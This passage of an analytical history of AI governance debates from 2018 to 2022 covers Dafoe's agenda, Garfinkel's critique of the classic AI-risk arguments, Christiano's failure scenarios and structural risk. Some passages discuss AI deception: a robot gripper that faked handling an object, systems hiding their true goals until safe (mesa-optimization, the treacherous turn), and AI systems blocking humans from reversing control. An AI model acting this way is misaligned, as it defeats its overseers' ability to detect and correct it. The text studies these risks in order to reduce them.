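Dafoe writes that the agenda's focus on extreme risks does not necessarily mean that they are probable, or even that they are the most important risks. He emphasises them because he is addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritise extreme stakes, including many effective altruists and FHI's collaborators.

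### Questions that depend on the scenario

With several dangers on the list, researchers had to decide which questions would matter in different futures. Dafoe therefore begins with the speed of progress. If a single breakthrough brought superhuman ability at most tasks at once, studying the order in which abilities arrive would be of little use. He says his questions about domestic politics, which include inequality and public opinion, are generally less relevant if machines that can reason across all domains arrive within ten years. International economics matters most in scenarios where AI does not yet give anyone a strategic military advantage, since security would dominate once it did.

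The difficulty of making AI safe matters just as much, and Dafoe sorts views of it by cost. On the easy view, developers could reliably prevent catastrophe by adding perhaps 1–10% to the cost of a system. The medium view puts the figure at 10–100%, and the hard view puts it above 100%, with no test launch before the real one. If safety is cheap and a small loss of performance matters little, ordinary incentives and regulation may be enough. If safety is expensive and the best performer takes most of the rewards, governments may need far more drastic arrangements. Nobody had measured the cost, so people who agreed about the dangers could disagree about how expensive safety would be and therefore want very different institutions.

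Dafoe also revisited arms control, which Shulman had examined in 2009. He listed six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and AI seemed to do worse than other domains on four of them. States would find it hard to agree on what compliance means and hard to verify it, they would risk a lot if a rival cheated, and they would be tempted to cheat themselves. AI might do better on the other two. States could come to see an existential danger in racing, and he considered relations between China and the West at the time relatively cooperative for potential rivals in an arms race.

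He described four possible international bodies, in order of strength. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second could also check compliance and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the development of dangerous AI, outside the reach of any great power.

### Superintelligence as an assumption, misuse as a present problem

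Dafoe and Flynn were also working with Bostrom on *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper that began from the older risk model. The first version dates from 2016. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is likely this century, and ask what would follow for policy.

People disagree about what policy is for, so the paper looks for changes of direction that would make sense from many starting points. For example, a world with superintelligence may have features that should lead people to give economic equality more weight than they do today, however much they already give it. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space.

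One such feature is enormous wealth. Giving each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year using only 5% of world output would require annual output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one measures it. That is roughly six doublings, and according to the paper, advanced AI could bring them about much faster than past growth did. At that level of wealth, even a person who cares only slightly about the poor should support the payment, because it would take so little away from what they value more, so it matters most that a very rich state gives something rather than nothing.

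Everyone also shares the danger. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk from someone else's project, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. The question of who should share the benefits hardly arises for a researcher who expects AI to cause only local accidents. It also applies only if the project succeeds, since there would be nothing to distribute if the system killed everyone.

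*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published in February 2018, covers ways that people could use AI over the next five years or so to attack computer systems, carry out physical attacks and threaten politics, for example with automated propaganda. Tailoring a deceptive email to one victim takes research, so attackers have usually had to choose between sending a few convincing emails and sending many unconvincing ones. AI could remove that trade-off by doing the research automatically. The report leaves out harm from competition between actors with no malicious intent, such as a race that lowers safety standards, though Brundage and his colleagues considered such harm important.

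Five months after Flynn advised people to wait, this report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that AI researchers consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on and publish. It could recommend action earlier because criminals, targets and defences already existed, and computer security offered practices to borrow. Dafoe lists the report under near-term security challenges, many of which he describes as "lite" versions of later, transformative ones. That gave people worried about superintelligence a reason to support the work, though the reason rested on a hope that its lessons would transfer well to the later challenges.

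This table matches some of the questions in the three documents with the danger that makes each one worth asking. The matching is partly interpretive, since several questions relate to more than one danger.

| Question | Document | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| How much time and money does safety take, and at what stage? | Agenda | Misaligned superhuman AI |
| Is a race more dangerous when the leader's margin is small? | Agenda | Misaligned superhuman AI, made likelier by competition |
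| Could AI make a nuclear first strike more attractive? | Agenda | Great-power war |
| Could a ruler repress people without the army's consent? | Agenda | Robust totalitarianism |
| Will countries cut taxes and welfare to attract capital? | Agenda | Value erosion from competition |
| What does a developer owe to everyone it puts at risk? | Superintelligence paper | Existential risk from superintelligence, and unfair shares if it succeeds |
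| Who could stop the spread of a cheap doomsday technology? | Superintelligence paper | Failure of global coordination |
| Which attacks will AI make cheaper or more effective? | Malicious-use report | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and states |

A solution to one of these problems may worsen another. Bostrom and colleagues worry that superintelligence could lead to the invention of a weapon so cheap that almost anyone could destroy humanity with it. They therefore want somebody to be able to "stabilise" the world in time, which might mean intensive global surveillance or a single authority that nobody can challenge. They suggest that it could be better to favour a path on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, in case that actor has to intervene. Someone who fears robust totalitarianism most would see this as close to the catastrophe they want to prevent.

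Dafoe identifies security and autonomy as two crucial principles in tension, and asks what the least intrusive form of stabilisation would be. He also mentions that cryptography might let authorities search data for evidence of a crime without being able to read the rest. If that worked well enough, people who feared a doomsday weapon and people who feared a police state could accept the same monitoring system. The question of how to stabilise with the least intrusion belongs to ideal governance, which he calls the least developed of his three clusters, both in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance.

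## The original argument is questioned, 2018–2020

Dafoe's agenda listed misaligned superintelligence alongside three other catastrophes without claiming that any of them was likely. In a talk the same year, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at FHI, asked an audience of effective altruists how good their reasons for working on AI were. He had entered the field because of *Superintelligence*, which he at first found convincing. He reported that only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to risks from AI, and that probably fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. But careers advisers were recommending the field and people were changing jobs to enter it, so he thought the community should check the argument before committing more.

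### Importance without influence

Many people in the audience would have accepted that people should work on AI because effects on future generations matter most, technology will make their world very different from ours, and AI will probably change it more than most technologies. Garfinkel agreed with all three premises but denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that an Englishman in 1780 who foresaw how important industry would become could still have done very little that would foreseeably improve the world today. To have lasting influence, a person needs to find an outcome that is still undecided and that will last for a very long time once it is decided.

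This objection also applies to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which compares AI's effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A technology could easily meet that definition even if no one in 2018 had a way to steer it.

Garfinkel then considered how people today might have a lasting influence on the effects of AI. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but a mid-sized war, however terrible, might make no difference a few centuries later. Early decisions about AI might also become permanent, much as parts of the US Constitution have lasted so far. But apart from some decisions in the history of the major religions, he could think of few that had lasted very long, and people had rarely been able to predict which ones would turn out well.

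A questioner suggested that AI differs from steam engines because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel partly agreed that people might hand over so much responsibility to machines that they could no longer take it back. But he didn't expect this soon, and if the handover took a thousand years, people working today would have little influence over it.

The remaining possibility was an accident severe enough to derail civilisation. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued for this possibility in more detail than for any other. Garfinkel examined their case at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He recorded it about a year before publication, so it mostly reflects his views in 2019.

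### The missing argument for a sudden jump

Garfinkel borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for the start of the classic story. In it, AI has only modest effects for years, and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a single system that can do roughly what a human mind can do. That system then improves itself to superintelligence. Garfinkel noticed that early writers had argued at length for the leap to superintelligence but had mostly assumed the sudden arrival of the first system. As far as he could remember, *Superintelligence* never compared this sudden arrival with the alternative, in which AI systems take over more tasks each year.

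Under that alternative, the first system able to do everything a person can do will already be far better than people at most things, and many other capable systems will exist alongside it. Developers could follow trends and prepare, and they would see small failures before large ones. Garfinkel gave the example of a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. If training methods tend to produce deception, developers with thousands of systems in use should catch some clumsy attempts long before any system could deceive them with catastrophic results. They could also use the intermediate systems to monitor newer ones.

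Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic story below 10%, and called the number somewhat made up. But he gave at least a one in three chance that technological and economic change would eventually speed up radically, partly because machines could free progress from its dependence on the number of human researchers. If that happened, he gave less than a 5% chance that the transition to the faster pace would take two years or less. Change could therefore become very fast without a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in capability. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also expected a fairly continuous path, sometimes used economic growth to make the disagreement more precise. According to Garfinkel, Christiano thought it really unlikely that the world would suddenly jump to a year of 50% growth.

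Other people, especially at MIRI, did expect a jump. Some pointed to evolution, since relatively few generations separate an ancestor with crude tools from a species that went to the Moon. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a single insight might be enough for a jump. Others argued that if computing power mainly drives progress, and developers will soon have about as much as a human brain uses, then systems that match people may arrive soon, and therefore abruptly. Garfinkel replied that AI, like most technologies, had improved through many small gains, and that he knew of no written version of the evolutionary argument longer than a page.

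One critic told him that he was undervaluing arguments just because nobody had written them up. The complaint has some merit, because although a missing paper is a reason to doubt that anyone has tested an idea, it is weak evidence about whether the idea is true.

### Goals and ability develop together

In the paperclip story, someone has a superintelligence and then gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out that this order is mostly reversed in machine learning, where developers give a system feedback and it becomes competent at whatever the feedback rewards.

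Suppose developers want a robot to clean houses and reward it for removing dust. As it improves, it starts throwing out dusty valuables and tearing open cushions. Developers would stop training it this way long before it became superintelligent, because nobody would want to use it. To build one that people would buy, they first need a better way to convey what people care about, for example by having the robot learn from human reactions. Safety researchers were already working on such methods. If Garfinkel is right, alignment research is partly research on making systems useful, and there may be no separate deadline for finishing it.

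That would also change the problem for governance. In the 2013 race model, every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. But if misalignment makes a product worse, competition gives developers some reason to align it, and a regulator can focus on failures that customers would not notice.

There may be many such failures. Garfinkel used Christiano's example of an AI system that plans cities. The effects of a bad plan are much harder to see than a torn cushion, so developers might have methods good enough to produce plausible plans but not to reveal what is wrong with them. He called this an "unhappy valley". He also acknowledged that someone who wanted to cause destruction might keep training a system that everyone else would abandon.

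Garfinkel had a related doubt about the inference from instrumental convergence. Early writers argued that most possible goals would lead a very capable system to behave terribly, so developers would probably build a system that did. He answered that most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane. Engineers don't choose designs at random, and small adjustments to a trained system usually change its behaviour only slightly.

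MIRI researchers had just published a newer argument that challenged this reply. Training might produce a system that behaves as its developers want while pursuing a different goal, a possibility they called "mesa-optimization". Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Such an AI system might hide its real goal until it no longer needed to. Garfinkel admitted that he did not fully understand the argument. He again answered that if progress is gradual, some systems will hide their goals badly, much as children lie badly before they learn to lie well.

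So most of his reassurance depends on whether AI progress will be discontinuous, and he accepted that it weakens the more sudden progress is. He reported that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof, which is a reason to distrust the proof but does not show that the theorem is false. He still thought AI safety and governance were among the best things to work on, because so few people did and no other cause had a decisive argument either.

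### What the jump was holding up

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, explained how the parts of the older argument fit together. He wrote it in February 2019, while at GovAI, and published it on 25 May. He credited Garfinkel with many of its ideas, so his critique is not independent of Garfinkel's.

In his analysis, *Superintelligence* focuses on alignment, assumes that AI progress will be discontinuous, and concludes that existential catastrophe is likely. Its argument depends on discontinuity in three places. A system can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far ahead of every other system, and if progress were gradual, its rivals would be nearly as capable. Developers lose the chance to learn by trial and error only if no weaker system has failed in a similar way first. And a treacherous turn can surprise them only if earlier systems have not already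 tried something like it and failed.

Some newer arguments kept the worry about alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, while others dropped both. Adamczewski found that none of them was as fully developed as Bostrom's original argument, and that many no longer clearly led to the same conclusion. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, published a list of distinct arguments in 2019, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. Garfinkel recommended it in the interview with Lempel and colleagues as a guide to the growing number of arguments.

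### Losing control without a jump

The best-known replacement came from Christiano (2019), who posted *What failure looks like* on 17 March. He said that failure would probably look different from the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He described the failure he expected in two parts.

In Part I, Christiano argued that machine learning will make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and that this could produce a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In his city-planning example, a council uses AI systems to shorten journeys and raise property values, and both figures improve every year. If the plans also make neighbourhoods lonelier, and nobody has a good measure of loneliness, the systems won't take this into account and the council may not find out. Once similar systems also run firms, schools and ministries,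 the measured targets could shape society more than the things people meant them to stand for.

Part II of *What failure looks like* compares training to a competitive economy or a natural ecosystem, either of which can favour "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. Such patterns may eventually dominate a system's behaviour and cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano had removed the jump in capability from the argument, but developers who improved their systems steadily for decades could still lose control of them quite abruptly.

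Both parts keep the premise that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended, but neither assumes that one system will get far ahead of the rest or that the outcome will depend on the conduct of a single project. A governance researcher who accepts them has less reason to ask who will win the race and more reason to ask how ordinary institutions hand over their decisions to AI systems. If Part I is right, researchers need to find out which targets organisations give their systems and who could notice harm that those targets don't measure. Part II makes it important to know how much a society could still do if it had to switch off many systems at once.

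In a comment, Carl Shulman objected that the post's calm tone misled readers into imagining a future in which no robot armies seize power. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so in a conflict with AI systems, humanity would face military force it could not defeat.

Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's reasoning. As Garfinkel recounts it, Hanson thought Christiano was describing what economists call a principal–agent problem, as when a patient hires a doctor whose interests differ slightly from the patient's and cannot fully check the doctor's work. Hanson took Christiano to be saying that this arrangement would be disastrous if the agent were much smarter. He replied that the economic literature gives no reason to think a smarter doctor is a worse one. Christiano responded, and the discussion more or less stopped there.

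The comparison may fail because a patient who distrusts a doctor can find another or go to court. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, nearly everyone doing anything would oppose a reversal, and the AI systems could prevent one. His account is also relevant to Garfinkel's earlier question about influence, because it describes how a series of small, reversible steps could end in something permanent, though it does not establish that this will happen soon.

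Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, explained in a summary of Adamczewski's piece why such a scenario needs no jump. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable system and the next one. But a large gap between AI systems and humans is enough for humans to lose control of the future, and gradual progress can create that gap just as well as a jump can.

Adamczewski had asked why people would not correct misaligned systems early, while the systems were still weak. Shah was not satisfied with this answer to the risk, because early misalignment might be obvious but still hard to fix. A weak system could also be "aligned enough" to be worth using, which would give its owners a reason to keep it. He expected people to handle the problem if it arose, but he said this came mostly from a general faith in humanity, not from a specific account of how they would do it.

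This is a stronger reply to Garfinkel than the evolutionary argument. Garfinkel had good reasons to think that gradual progress would give people warning, but they might not act on it. He himself named climate change as a danger that people had seen coming and still handled badly.

### Many services in place of one mind

Eric Drexler, a colleague of Garfinkel's at FHI, questioned whether the agent at the centre of the classic story would exist. By Garfinkel's account, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people overestimate how important very general systems will be. Many specialised systems, each providing some service, might together do everything that humans do, and more.

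In 2019 the evidence seemed to favour him. Most AI systems were narrow, and it was easier to build a separate system for each of several Atari games than one that played them all well. Specialisation also tends to increase with complexity. Larger organisms have more specialised cells, and industrial economies have more specialised workers. Finally, the classic accident scenarios all involve very general systems, so a developer who takes them seriously has a reason to build narrow ones.

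This view keeps the expectation that AI will surpass humans, and even the worry about what a general agent might do, but drops the premise that progress leads to such an agent. Instead, people could choose whether to build one. Governance researchers would then want to know what might tempt a company to combine narrow services into one system with wide powers, and whether customers, insurers or regulators could make keeping them separate more attractive. They would also have to study harm that arises from interactions between services, even when each works as its owner intends.

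Garfinkel gave no firm verdict on this model in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. He thought the most likely future might be a mixture of systems with different degrees of generality and independence, which would be hard to describe in advance. Lempel asked whether development would push a much more general robot towards alignment as strongly as it would a robot that only cleaned. Garfinkel imagined adding errands, email and even military planning to the cleaning robot's tasks, and saw no clear reason why giving it goals would then become separate from making it capable.

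### Misuse, war and competition

Dafoe's agenda already included several dangers that don't require misalignment, and Adamczewski examined three kinds of argument based on them. The only premise these arguments share with the original one is that AI will give people great new powers. They apply even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want, no matter how slowly the systems improve.

The governance question about misuse is still the one Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised in 2018: which attacks does AI make easier, and for whom?

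The argument from war needs a longer chain of reasoning. Two nuclear powers deter each other because each can strike back after an attack. Garfinkel mentioned that AI might help one side locate the other's weapons, or guide underwater drones that follow its submarines, which would make retaliation less certain. This is a problem for people who study deterrence and military procurement, and a method for aligning superintelligence would not solve it. Someone who mainly wants to prevent war should also compare AI with other causes of war. Garfinkel was not sure that AI would be more destabilising over the next couple of decades than hypersonic missiles, which are very hard to intercept, and he thought US–China relations might matter more than either.

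The temptation to attack first that Dafoe described depends on a belief that a rival's AI will soon be unbeatable. That belief is dangerous even if it is false, so researchers who reject the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities may still need to know which officials hold that belief.

Competition, which Dafoe had feared would lead to value erosion, is the most abstract of the three. The research on it is about agreements that could restrain everyone at once.

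Adamczewski complained that it was unclear why all these arguments applied to AI in particular and not to any important technology, and that the harms they described were rarely existential in scale. These complaints matter most to a longtermist deciding whether to prioritise AI over pandemics or nuclear weapons. The harms could still be real, and a political scientist can want to prevent a war without proof that it would end civilisation. Shah, whose own work did not address these risks, said he had no idea how likely they were.

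### Changed minds or new people

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift". He said that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, its members should ask whether they are looking for reasons to keep doing what they already do. He thought this was happening to some extent, including in himself. He had first entered the field because of concern about existential accidents, but by then he gave relatively more weight to war and instability. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion and now worried about accidents that did not require one.

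Changing arguments in this way can be reasonable, since a person may discover that one argument is weak and another is strong. It looks worse if people always find a new argument just in time to support the old conclusion, particularly if the new argument is less developed than the one it replaces.

Garfinkel answered questions about the interview online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He was fairly confident that average views had shifted over the previous three years. People had become less inclined to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities or the very early arrival of advanced AI, and their concerns had become more diverse. He thought new evidence could not explain all of this. A 2018 post by Christiano against a fast transition had been influential, but it could have been written in the mid-2000s, and Hanson had made similar points in 2008. Garfinkel suspected that people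 had deferred too much to one another, each assuming that somebody else had checked the argument.

Another participant, who also knew FHI from the inside, remembered it differently. He had heard staff at key organisations say as early as summer 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Most people he knew who had considered views had not changed them much. He thought the change came largely from younger people with machine learning backgrounds, who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI. Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He added that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave had not started out in machine learning, and he suspected they had all moved into it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach.

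This account relies on the memories of a few people, who disagree even about the dates but agree that the stated concerns had become more varied. Some of that may have been a change in what people published, since the same participant suspected that Christiano was explaining worries he might always have had. Wei Dai, another contributor to these debates, objected to the suggestion that nobody had seen the problems before and pointed to his own earlier posts. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to suggest that.

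### Asking people for their reasons

Garfinkel's main practical complaint was about the quality of the published arguments. *Superintelligence* spent more than a hundred pages on one vision of the danger, which he no longer found very compelling. He had more sympathy for some of the newer arguments, but these often consisted of a couple of blog posts. He would not have felt comfortable sending millions of dollars or large numbers of people into a field on that basis. For example, he wanted someone to go through the economic literature and settle the dispute between Hanson and Christiano, instead of leaving it as a ten-minute post and a five-minute reply.

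He also asked researchers to write down the version of the argument they believed. Many of these versions existed only in conversation or in private documents, so a newcomer who found a gap in the published case couldn't be sure whether someone had already filled it. Adamczewski likewise wanted people to say which argument motivated them. He thought this would help funders judge how much funding AI deserved, help researchers choose between strategies, and prevent needless quarrels with sceptics who had refuted an argument the other side no longer used.

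Which risk a person fears matters most for governance when they choose a strategy. A person who fears a treacherous turn after a sudden jump in AI capabilities has little use for a system of reporting accidents, because the first serious accident may be too catastrophic to recover from. Someone persuaded by Part I of Christiano's post would value such reports, but the reports would miss any harm that nobody measures. A person who mainly fears war might prefer to spend the same money on talks between military officers. If all three say only that they work on "AI risk", they may fund one another's projects without noticing that they disagree.

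Later writers did some of what Garfinkel and Adamczewski had asked for. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents each argument separately, with counterarguments. Its argument about misaligned agents is that humans will build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to achieve them, so AI will mostly control the future. This argument does not mention a sudden jump. Researchers also began to collect opinions more systematically, starting with a survey in 2020.

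## Structural risk and the case for a broad portfolio, 2019–2022

By 2019, people in the field were worried about several dangers that did not fit the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. For example, AI might make two governments so nervous about each other that one of them starts a war, even though nobody has misused an AI system and every system has worked as its designers intended.

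Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" for such cases in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article on the law and national security website Lawfare. They argued that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, such as a criminal's order or a machine's mistake, and so lead to remedies like punishing the criminal or training the engineer. In many situations these remedies would leave the danger about as large as before, because somebody else in the same position would do the same thing. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

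Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped cause and widen the war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology could contribute to a war without anyone misusing it.

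### Incentives behind a crash and a crisis

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that preventing similar crashes also requires changing the pressures engineers face, for example through regulation and liability rules that apply to every company.

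Automated weapons create a similar problem without a regulator to solve it. Commanders in two rival countries might prefer to have a person choose targets, because they know that a weapon that chooses its own may make terrible mistakes. But a machine reacts faster, and neither country wants to be slower. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would go down this path only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If the other side reasons in the same way, a rumour that one country has automated its defences may lead both to do so. If a drone then strayed across a border during a crisis, one system could fire and the other could fire back before anyone had time to call the other side.

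An engineer who made these weapons more accurate would reduce the chance of a mistaken shot, but would also give both countries another reason to rely on them. A general who refused to automate would slow one army without making the other more cautious. The two governments could remove the danger only by acting together, for instance by agreeing to keep a person involved in the decision to fire and letting inspectors check. A legislature can impose such a rule on everyone within a country, but no authority can impose one on all countries.

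In both examples, competition affects how people use AI, but AI can also change the competition. If it makes nuclear weapons easier to locate, a possibility that Garfinkel also raised, even a government with purely defensive aims may feel pressure to escalate first. A resulting war might involve no AI system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still count AI among its causes.

They concluded that the field needed social scientists and historians, many of whom spend their careers studying how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily intending them. They also concluded that work on international norms needed to start early, because countries would have to agree on what the problem is, where to draw a line, how to monitor compliance and how to punish anyone who crossed the line. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer showed that rivals can sometimes reach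 such an agreement.

The new term soon caused confusion because people began to treat structural risk as a third category alongside the other two. To correct this, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a way of examining any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but also involved some incompetence. One reader objected to describing it simply as an accident, since the engineers had made a choice. Clarke later decided that the categories mostly added confusion, and that it was enough to remember that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them. The narrower meaning, harm with no single person at fault, is still convenient if people don't use it to divide a budget.

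### Three ways to picture advanced AI

Dafoe built on this idea in a 2020 essay written mainly for longtermists. He described three perspectives on advanced AI and argued that people worried about existential risk had relied too heavily on one of them.

From the superintelligence perspective, the central problem is an AI agent with abilities vastly greater than any human's. Dafoe thought this perspective most useful for scenarios in which progress is very fast. He identified two governance problems in addition to the technical problem of alignment. The first is managing competition between developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race. The second is that the winner must decide who controls the system and who shares its benefits, which he compared to designing a constitution. Progress on one problem can make another easier. If developers compete less fiercely, they have more time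 to solve alignment, and better technical methods of verification could help countries keep agreements.

The ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a large and varied population of AI systems. Some may resemble agents, while others are more like services or corporations, as in Drexler's model. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a harsher version, in which machine agents live at subsistence level and displace biological humans from the economy without a superintelligence ever taking over.

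Finally, Dafoe considered AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which he thought was roughly how most economists and policy analysts saw it. Even mundane systems could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap, help a few firms dominate their markets and undermine nuclear stability. Similarly, the combustion engine made strategic bombers possible and contributed to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to attribute these effects to anyone's negligence or malice.

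These perspectives imply different priorities for researchers. If one system may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, the few groups most likely to build it matter most, so researchers should concentrate on helping those laboratories develop a good culture, sound organisation and enough safety expertise. On the ecology and general-purpose-technology views, the danger may be just as great, but it arises in many more scenarios, and existing social systems have more influence over the outcomes. Researchers then need to understand markets, ministries and armies, and they need help from people who already do.

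Dafoe argued that superintelligence would be enough to create existential risk, but that such risk could also arise without it. He did not ask anyone to drop superintelligence as a concern, but even people who worried only about it would want to anticipate the economy and international politics of the world in which it would appear.

### Pathways without a superintelligence

Dafoe listed five pathways that the second and third perspectives make easier to see. One is nuclear instability, for the reasons he had given with Zwetsloot, along with the risk that autonomous systems escalate a crisis very quickly. Another is general turbulence between countries. A country that technology is making stronger may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't exploit its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

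In a third pathway, inequality and surveillance lead to authoritarian rule and, in the extreme case, to the robust totalitarianism described in Dafoe's 2018 agenda. The fourth is a decline in "epistemic security", a society's ability to agree on facts and deliberate competently. A democracy that has lost this ability will be worse at governing in general, including governing AI. The last is value erosion, in which competition makes people give up whatever doesn't help them win.

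Several of these are what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential risk factors, which raise existential risk indirectly. Dafoe compared them to smoking, since preventing people from smoking can do more against cancer than paying for chemotherapy. Doctors have measured how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, but nobody has a similar figure for how much political polarisation raises the chance of an existential catastrophe. The analogy therefore justifies looking at risk factors but doesn't show that any particular one deserves funding. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) followed this line of thought, using the structural perspective to look for indirect routes from narrow AI systems to existential catastrophe.

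A reader challenged the claim about competition. He wrote that customers often pay more for safety, as they do with baby products, and that companies then compete to provide it. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them, so manufacturers that omitted seat belts were giving people what they wanted. On this view, the problem with unsafe AI is that it endangers people who didn't buy it.

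Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't also help a developer win. How much of this a developer sacrifices depends on how much a little extra effort would raise its chance of winning. In a lottery, or for a competitor who is far ahead or hopelessly behind, extra effort makes almost no difference. When two developers are level, it may decide the outcome, so both are tempted to sacrifice whatever they have. He agreed that harm to third parties can make the problem much worse, but maintained that people will take excessive risks in a close contest even when they endanger only themselves. His argument is compatible with the 2013 race model, in which a larger lead allowed the leader to be more careful, but it applies to anything a competitor values, including privacy or equality.

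### Where the value of research lies

In the essay, Dafoe also used a two-stage model to explain how research is supposed to help. Research first creates assets, which include technical solutions but also advisers who understand the subject and whom officials trust. Later, these assets may help a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an activist to make an important decision well.

In what Dafoe called the product model, a funder pays for the answer to a specific question, as when a government funds vaccine research. In the field-building model, most of the benefit comes from the process of doing the research, as researchers become more competent and gain authority, junior people receive training, and experts from other disciplines join in. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product. He thought the product mattered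 more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half the value.

His reason was that nobody could solve the main problems in advance. He considered international control of AI one of the most important, and predicted that any blueprint written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard to anticipate an arms race. But when governments tried to control the bomb in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, personalities and details of the technology that Wells could not have known. It helped to have capable experts at hand whom the decision-makers trusted. This view may not change most researchers' daily work, since people gain skill and credibility mainly by trying to produce good research.

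Dafoe offered no calculation for the 80%, and the estimate supported the work of the centre he directed, which trained researchers, so it is best treated as an informed opinion. The estimate also makes failure hard to detect, because when a report has no effect on policy, its funder can still hope that the author learned something.

Another nuclear example suggests that the two kinds of value may be hard to separate. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and led its grantmaking on AI governance, described it in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations funded a task force that reported on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. The president of one foundation arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to present the report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped to draft their bill.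 By 2013 the programme that followed had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", which supports the product model. But it might have had no effect if its authors had not known their subject and reached the right people at the right time. Muehlhauser added that he was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons.

### The price of breadth

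Dafoe wanted "a broad and diverse portfolio" of research because nobody knew which dynamics would matter most. He hoped the community would build close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking instead of working in isolation. He later made a similar argument to scholars in his handbook chapter, calling for the field to have an expansive and ambitious scope.

The broad portfolio is sensible because a community that relies on one risk model wastes most of its effort if the model is wrong, and Garfinkel had just found serious gaps in the argument that first brought many of these people together. But it also makes it harder to decide what to do next. A funder who thinks many topics matter has to compare a study of submarine detection with one of labour markets, without any common measure of their value. Dafoe conceded that prioritisation had become "harder and more important",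 and left most of the ranking to further work.

His three perspectives don't provide the ranking. All three may be true at once, so a funder cannot assign them probabilities that add up to 100% and divide the money accordingly. The broad definition of the problem also makes almost any project easier to justify. Under the older model, a project had to affect the development or control of a superintelligence. Now it only has to reduce some risk factor, which almost any study of AI and society might do.

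Another reader questioned why people planning for a secret government project to build superintelligence belonged in the same field as people protecting economic equality. Someone replied that both groups need some of the same expertise, such as knowledge of how states developed nuclear weapons, and that it was too early to specialise. The sceptical reader doubted that nuclear history would help much with inequality, and he was probably right. The better argument for a common field is that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing.

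### The survey of August 2020

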